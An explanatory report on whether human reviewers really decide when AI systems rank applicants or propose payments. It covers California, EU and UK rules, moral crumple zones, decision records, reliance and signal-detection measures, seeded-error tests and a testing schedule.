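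### California's three conditions

California's rules on automated decisions cover businesses, so a nonprofit foundation would normally fall outside them. The rules impose extra duties when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about consumers. According to the National Law Review, to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The law firm Kegler Brown explains that if any of these is missing, the business has made the decision without human involvement.

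An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially" facilitates human decisions. This could have included a ranking that strongly influences a careful reader. The CPPA (2025) later modified the definition.

| | When human involvement counts | What follows if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | The text has no definition; under SCHUFA, even a score can be the decision if others rely on it heavily | A prohibition, with exceptions and safeguards |
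| UK | When it is meaningful, judged partly by how far the decision rests on profiling | Permission in most cases, with safeguards |
| California | When the person understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Extra duties for the business |

The difference matters for a manager who reads every CV, understands the scores and can overrule them, but almost always follows them. She seems to count as involved under California's test. In the EU, her record of following the scores could help show that the supplier's score was the decision.

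California also has a standard for appeals. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated decision making under the microscope*, a business may be exempt from some consumer rights provisions if it provides substantive, documented human review. The reviewer on appeal has to understand the output and be able to change the decision.

### Moral crumple zones and false reassurance

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision also create someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. In her comparison, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched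 off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft. They made real mistakes, but the automation had also given them little practice for that situation.

The foundation's administrator is in a similar position. The agent's developer can point to the approval button, and her manager can point to her click. But a reviewer who had half an hour, the original bank details and the power to refuse can fairly be blamed for approving an obvious fraud.

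Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, worries more about the public than about the reviewer. In a 2022 paper, he argued that people generally can't do the oversight that policies require of them, so these policies legitimise flawed systems. An official who would never let software refuse someone a benefit may accept the same software once a caseworker has to sign each refusal, even if the caseworker catches few errors.

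*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's alternative, institutional oversight. The organisation would have to justify and evaluate the system before using it, and the proposal would then need democratic review and approval. For the foundation, that might mean testing the software on past candidates and getting the trustees' approval before any manager sees a score.

The best reply to both critics is that people need somebody to argue with, as the charity that came fourth can argue with the panel's chair. In the SCHUFA case, the lender couldn't explain the woman's score and the agency wouldn't explain it fully. A named person with real authority can answer people in her position better than a committee that approved the software two years ago.

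This reply is a stronger argument for a good appeal process than for having a person sign off on every decision. Under the UK rules, for example, a person can obtain human intervention after the software has decided. Defenders of routine sign-off would need to show that it prevents more wrong decisions than automation with an appeal, at a similar cost. Defenders of appeals also need evidence, because many people never appeal. If the software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 60% of those cases, 970 people remain wrongly rejected.

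Supporting Green's position would require evidence that human oversight leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have refused, and that institutional review stops more of the harmful ones. The ICO's findings support part of this, since employers cited human involvement to describe their software as decision support, even though that involvement often wasn't real. But the ICO didn't test whether those employers would otherwise have given up the software. Researchers could establish how common crumple zones are by examining a series of failures and comparing who got the blame with what each person had known and been able to change.

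### A decision record for the panel

The panel can protect both its applicants and its members by recording how it decided. The ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved, but a log entry such as "Approved, J. Smith, 14:32" records very little of that. The entry looks the same whether Smith spent the afternoon on the application or clicked the button while on the phone. It identifies her as the person to blame, but doesn't show what she saw, what she thought beforehand or whether she could have refused.

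For the library's grant, a more useful record might look like this:

| What to record | The library's entry | What someone can check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option set | 46 groups applied and a filter removed six. Members read the ten finalists and 15 of the other 30 | Which applications nobody read |
| Ranking | The AI gave the library 70 and the charity 74. Members saw this 85 minutes into the meeting | Whether they formed a view first |
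| Weights | The AI weighted need and track record equally. The panel had already chosen 70% and 30%, which put the library ahead | Whether the weights changed to suit a favourite |
| First ballots | Two of five members chose the library | Where the panel started |
| Changes | One member switched after learning that the library had run a children's group for six years | Whether discussion affected the result |
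| Reasons | Nobody else offers evening classes within 14 miles. Two members object that there is no tutor | Whether the chair can answer the charity |
| Authority and time | Each member had five hours to read, and the meeting lasted 135 minutes. A majority could fund any applicant without further approval | Whether the panel could have chosen differently |

Software can fill in most of the table. It should lock the first ballots before it reveals the ranking and keep the old version when anyone edits an entry, because otherwise a member can invent an independent view after seeing the ranking. It should also ask the panel for the same kind of explanation whether it follows the AI or not, so that an override takes no extra work.

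The panel can keep the ballots private by publishing only the totals and letting someone outside the panel open individual ballots if there is a complaint.

Even this record can mislead, because a member may have booked five hours and spent only two of them reading, and an AI can write plausible reasons for any award in seconds. The row on authority and time is still the most important for the members' protection, because it records how much of each the foundation gave them. The administrator's approvals need the same row, with her 24 seconds per proposal and the name of the manager who set her workload.

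## Testing whether people really decide

The foundation's records can show that its administrator had three minutes to check a payment, but not whether she would have stopped a wrong one. The only way to find out is to give her some wrong payments and see whether she stops them.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Most organisations already know how often their reviewers agree with the machine, but that rate doesn't show whether the reviewers are really deciding. If the machine is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, but so does one who rejects every 20th recommendation without reading it. On yes-or-no questions, the second reviewer is right about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), which is worse than the machine alone. Setting a target for overrides doesn't help, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting more recommendations at random.

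Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Both measures count bad advice as well as good. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that even the share of correct advice people follow can mislead, because they may have reached the same answer without it.

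### Two reliance ratios

To separate these cases, a tester needs to know the correct answer and what the person thought before seeing the advice. Suppose a hiring manager checks whether 100 past applicants met the job's requirements. For each applicant, she answers yes or no, sees the AI's answer and may then change hers.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
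| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two ratios for testing this, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is correct, here 18 of 30 cases, or 0.60. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was correct and the advice is wrong, here 6 of 10, also 0.60.

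Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never changes her mind scores the reverse. A tester therefore has to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A designer who measured only relative AI reliance would have concluded that the examples helped.

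The ratios leave out the 60 cases in which the manager and the AI started with the same answer, and the number of remaining cases can be small. If the ratio is 6 of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Asking for a first answer may also change how she works, so a tester can instead collect her unaided answers in a separate session some weeks earlier.

### A pathology experiment and its denominator

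In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both sessions, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

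The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%. This is the share of all 560 estimates made with the AI in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened 38 times. Many of the 560 could not have been such reversals, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate is therefore higher among correct first judgements that were followed by wrong advice, but the paper doesn't give the number of those judgements. If there were 100, for example, the experts abandoned 38% of them.

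Wrong advice overturned those 38 correct judgements, while correct advice fixed only 29 wrong ones. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI, because an estimate can move closer to the right percentage and still cross the 25% line in the wrong direction. The foundation should therefore decide which errors matter before it chooses a measure.

Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 27% one week may say 23% a fortnight later without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens. Time pressure didn't change the number of reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

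The choice of denominator matters just as much when the result looks reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. Pathologists corrected 477 earlier mistakes and made 32 correct diagnoses worse, 12 of them by adopting a wrong AI answer. Those 12 are 0.2% of all diagnoses, but 13% of the 93 in which the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's mistake. In the other 81, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, so it would be unfair to attribute all 93 errors to it.

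### Sensitivity and threshold

The administrator approving payments never gives a first answer, so the reliance ratios can't be calculated for her. Signal detection theory needs only her final decisions. It separates how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones (her sensitivity) from how much evidence of a problem she requires before she overrides a recommendation (her evidence threshold).

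Suppose she reviews 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. She catches eight of the wrong ones and overrides 18 of the 180 correct ones. In the terms that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses for overseers, her hit rate is 8/20, or 0.40, and her false alarm rate is 18/180, or 0.10. The formulas are

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

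Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.40 becomes −0.25 and 0.10 becomes −1.28. Her sensitivity is therefore −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03, and her threshold is half the sum of 0.25 and 1.28, or about 0.77. A sensitivity of zero would mean she overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. A threshold above zero means she leans towards accepting.

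Now suppose the foundation warns her that the AI makes mistakes. In the next 200 recommendations, she catches 12 of the 20 errors but also overrides 40 correct recommendations. Her threshold has fallen to 0.26, while her sensitivity is still about 1.02, so she objects more readily but is no better at recognising errors. She catches four more errors than before and makes 22 more needless overrides, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless override.

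Real data can show the same pattern. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice and 25.4% of the correct advice with explanations, compared with 40.0% and 30.1% without them. From these averages, the formulas give a threshold of 0.49 with explanations and 0.39 without, and a low sensitivity in both cases (0.35 and 0.27). The main change was that people accepted more of the advice, both correct and wrong. Benk and Miller's word puzzles also showed that a display can shift the threshold without changing accuracy.

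The formulas fail if she catches none of the errors or all of them, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances. Catching none of 20 then counts as 0.5/21, or about 2%. False alarms get the same correction.

Even with the correction, a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If she catches 8 of 20 errors, the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from roughly 19% to 64%. If she caught 80 of 200, it would run from 33% to 47%. The foundation would need about 95 errors on each screen to have a good chance of telling a 40% catch rate from a 60% one, and more if the same few people review them all.

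### Seeded errors

Few organisations will see that many errors in ordinary work. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the administrator has to review about 2,000 of them to see 20 errors, and nobody may know which 20 they were. A tester can solve both problems by inserting wrong recommendations on purpose, known as seeded errors. The ICO's *Human review*, the UK regulator's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

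The test mustn't send anyone's money to a thief. One safe procedure is as follows:

1. A tester copies old cases and changes one thing in each, such as the bank account. The changes should resemble mistakes the agent has really made.
2. The software marks each copy as a test in a field the administrator can't see, and blocks every marked item from payment, email and the live records, whatever she clicks.
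3. Before the first session, the tester approves a few of the copies himself to confirm that the block works.
4. The software mixes the copies into her queue at random.
5. As soon as she decides on a copy, the software removes it and tells her whether it was wrong.
6. At the end of the day, the tester checks that every copy has gone.

The administrator should know that tests will happen, but not when. Two tests a week among 300 proposals would give the foundation about 100 a year. If one proposal in ten is a test, she will probably look harder than usual, and her catch rate will overstate how much she normally catches. If missed tests count against her, she may start rejecting anything odd, so the foundation should track her needless overrides and use the results to adjust her workload instead of her pay.

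People working without the AI should also be tested on the items it gets wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. On items where the AI was wrong, trained tutors who saw its answer were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 52% for tutors who saw no AI answer. The AI's bad advice therefore accounts for roughly 14 percentage points, and the rest of the errors came from hard questions. Without the comparison group, the 66% would have looked like severe overreliance.

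Noticing an error is also different from being able to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and intervention as a separate question of whether the person has the opportunity and resources to act. To measure the two separately, designers can add a private "this looks wrong" button to the screen. If the administrator flags 12 errors out of 20 but overrides only eight, something is discouraging her from acting on the other four, perhaps the form she has to fill in, and more training in spotting errors won't fix that.

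### Errors that are too harsh

The errors planted in a test should include good applications with bad scores as well as bad applications with good scores. If managers reject low scorers with a click, as the ICO's findings suggest, a test that plants errors only among high scorers would miss the decisions managers make least carefully.

An experiment suggests that people may be particularly slow to correct an AI that marks too severely. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of five out of ten, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was eight, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was two. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested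 mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. That raw difference of 0.2 points is about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from an estimate of 0.30 points that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no reliable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

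Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. That explanation is doubtful because the paper also reports that teachers rated the human marker as more able in both situations. Because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment gives better evidence that they had an effect than of why they did. Each teacher marked only one exercise, and no real pupil's grade depended on it.

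The physicians in Sánchez's review, by contrast, followed wrong advice about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Since the label sometimes matters, the test should use the same label as the live system. If a foundation has a colleague write scores to stand in for the AI's and tells its panel they are the colleague's, it may underestimate how much the panel will defer to the live system.

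### Shuffled orders

Changing the order of the applications shows whether people are responding to the applications themselves or to their places on the list. In this test, the order on the panel's screen changes while the AI's output stays the same.

The tester takes old shortlists, removes the rank numbers and shows them to different people in random orders. Suppose 100 people see the library's application first and 62% choose it, while another 100 see it third and 41% choose it. The position effect is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. With only 30 people in each group, the margin would be about 25 points, and the same difference could be due to chance.

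A panel of five can still run a version of this test. If each member picks one application from each of 20 old shortlists of three, the panel makes 100 choices. The order is shuffled separately for each member, so if position doesn't matter, each position should be chosen about a third of the time. If the first position is chosen 45 times, chance is unlikely to be the reason. The tester can then repeat the test with new shortlists, showing AI rank numbers again but assigning them at random, to see how much the numbers add to the effect of position. The tester should tell members afterwards that the ranks were fake.

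The foundation should assign random ranks only in replayed cases, because a real applicant given a random rank could lose a grant. Shuffling a live list that shows no rank numbers is harmless.

### First and final ballots

The panel's private ballots show when its members changed their minds. Suppose five members make three picks each, and six of the 15 picks match the AI's top three on the first ballot. Seven match after a 45-minute discussion, and 12 match once the AI's ranking is on the screen. In this example, the ranking influenced the panel much more than the discussion did.

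That may have been sensible if the ranking came with a fact everybody had missed. The recorded reasons should then mention that fact. If they only repeat points made before the ranking appeared, the members probably deferred to the ranking.

The tester can also use the ballots to check whether dissent affects awards, by counting the meetings in which the panel chose a candidate that only a minority had supported at first. But a foundation that makes awards twice a year won't have many meetings to count, and some dissenters are wrong. Replaying a case gives a clearer answer. Two groups discuss the same finalists, but in one group a single member knows that the manager of one of the charities is leaving. If several pairs of groups make the same awards with and without that fact, one member's knowledge isn't affecting the decision.

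### Two criteria for success

The foundation then needs two criteria for judging these figures. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, and they should not do worse than people without it. In the example with 100 job applicants, the manager was right 65 times at first and 79 times in the end, while the AI was right 85 times. She comfortably met the second criterion but failed the first, because she was still right less often than the AI alone.

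If cases in which she and the AI begin with the same answer don't change, the reliance ratios show what each criterion requires. She beats the AI when the correct answers she saves outnumber the correct advice she refuses:

10 × relative self-reliance > 30 × (1 − relative AI reliance).

With self-reliance of 0.60, she would need AI reliance above 0.80. She does better than she would alone when

30 × relative AI reliance > 10 × (1 − relative self-reliance),

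which takes AI reliance of only just over 0.13. The second criterion is so much easier because the AI is right three times as often as she is when they disagree.

In experiments, people working with AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people scored about 70% alone and between 70% and 77% with the AI, depending on the group and the screen, while the AI was right 80% of the time. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the reverse. When teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced, AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but no better than human-only teams.

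For factual questions, a person should stay in each decision only if she makes the answers more accurate than the machine's alone. If she makes them less accurate, the foundation is paying for worse answers. The main exception is when some errors cost far more than others. A reviewer who rejects some good £50 claims but stops one £50,000 fraud may be well worth having, so the tester should weight errors by cost before comparing totals.

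At a minimum, people should decide as accurately with the AI as without it before it is introduced. This needs a proper test, because a small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that decisions got no worse. The foundation could decide beforehand to tolerate a fall in accuracy of less than five percentage points. If accuracy is around 80% and the AI makes no real difference to it, the foundation would need about 1,000 separate cases with the AI and 1,000 without to have a good chance of ruling out a fall of five points or more.

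### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they feel in control is much easier than testing whether they really decide, and their answers are somewhat informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their self-reports explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

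The rest has to come from what people do. For scores, a tester can use the weight of advice, a measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe:

(final score − first score) / (AI's score − first score).

The panel member would have given the library 85, but she gave it 75 after seeing the AI's 70. Her weight is (75 − 85) / (70 − 85), or 0.67, which means she moved two thirds of the way to the AI's score. If she says afterwards that the AI hardly influenced her, the panel has reason to doubt such reports. One score proves little, though, because she might have changed her mind anyway. Her average over 20 applications would be more convincing, especially when compared with the changes she makes when she rescores applications without advice. The measure doesn't work when her first score equals the AI's.

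A stronger test is to change the recommendation itself. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale didn't weaken its influence, so people can evidently follow an adviser they know is biased.

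How much control people feel they have is worth measuring separately, because people who feel powerless may stop trying. If the administrator feels powerless but the tests show that her overrides take effect, the foundation may only need to show her their results. Reassuring her would make things worse if she feels in charge but misses most of the seeded errors.

### Choices with no correct answer

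The accuracy measures don't work for the awards themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that overreliance is harder to detect where no benchmark exists, although it may matter more there. A tester can still find out what the decision depends on.

A test could use four versions of the library's application. The AI's score is 70 in two of them and 85 in the other two, and one version in each pair names a tutor. Different people score each version. If the higher AI score raises their own scores by nine points on average and naming a tutor raises them by three, people are responding more to the AI's score than to a fact that two panel members thought important enough to record as an objection. Some response to the AI's score is reasonable, since it may reflect something people missed, but they had the whole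 application to read.

The tester can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the font or the applicant's name, and check that the scores don't change. He can also show members the same application twice, a few months apart. If their scores differ by 15 points, a four-point gap between the library and the charity means very little, regardless of its source.

Other tests concern the conditions people work in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account in which effective overseers need causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. To test causal power, the chair can use a practice copy of the system to try to fund the application the AI ranked last, and time how long it takes. A few questions about what the score leaves out would test the reviewers' knowledge. Comparing decisions from the first and last half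 hour of a session gives some idea of self-control. To check intentions, somebody should ask what the reviewers' managers reward.

### Before launch and during use

The foundation should test with its own staff where it can. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Whoever runs the tests should be independent of the software's supplier and of the manager who sets the workload.

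| When | Test | Reason to change something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | Compare people alone, the AI alone and both together on the same past cases | The combination fails the criterion chosen beforehand |
| Before launch | Plant harsh and lenient errors in a practice queue | Reviewers miss too many, or override too many correct answers |
| Before launch | Shuffle the order and change the AI's scores on replayed shortlists | Position or score matters more than the applications' contents |
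| Before launch | Carry out an override from start to finish | It takes longer than accepting |
| Every week | Plant two errors in the live queue, with the block in place | The catch rate falls over several months |
| Every meeting | Compare the ballots before and after the ranking | Picks move towards the AI without a new reason |
| After any change to the AI or the workload | Repeat the tests from before launch | Results are worse than at launch |

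Before it sees any results, the foundation should write down the figures that would make it act, or it will be tempted to call whatever it gets acceptable. It might decide that the administrator must catch at least 70% of planted bank account changes. At two tests a week, it would take about six months to collect 50 results. If she caught 25 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, which is entirely below 70% and so low enough to act on.

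A separate practice session can test whether the user would notice the whole system failing, which scattered errors won't show. The tester can make the agent steadily worse over an hour and record when the user first asks for it to be switched off. The heart-sound trial gives good reason to run this test, because few participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable.
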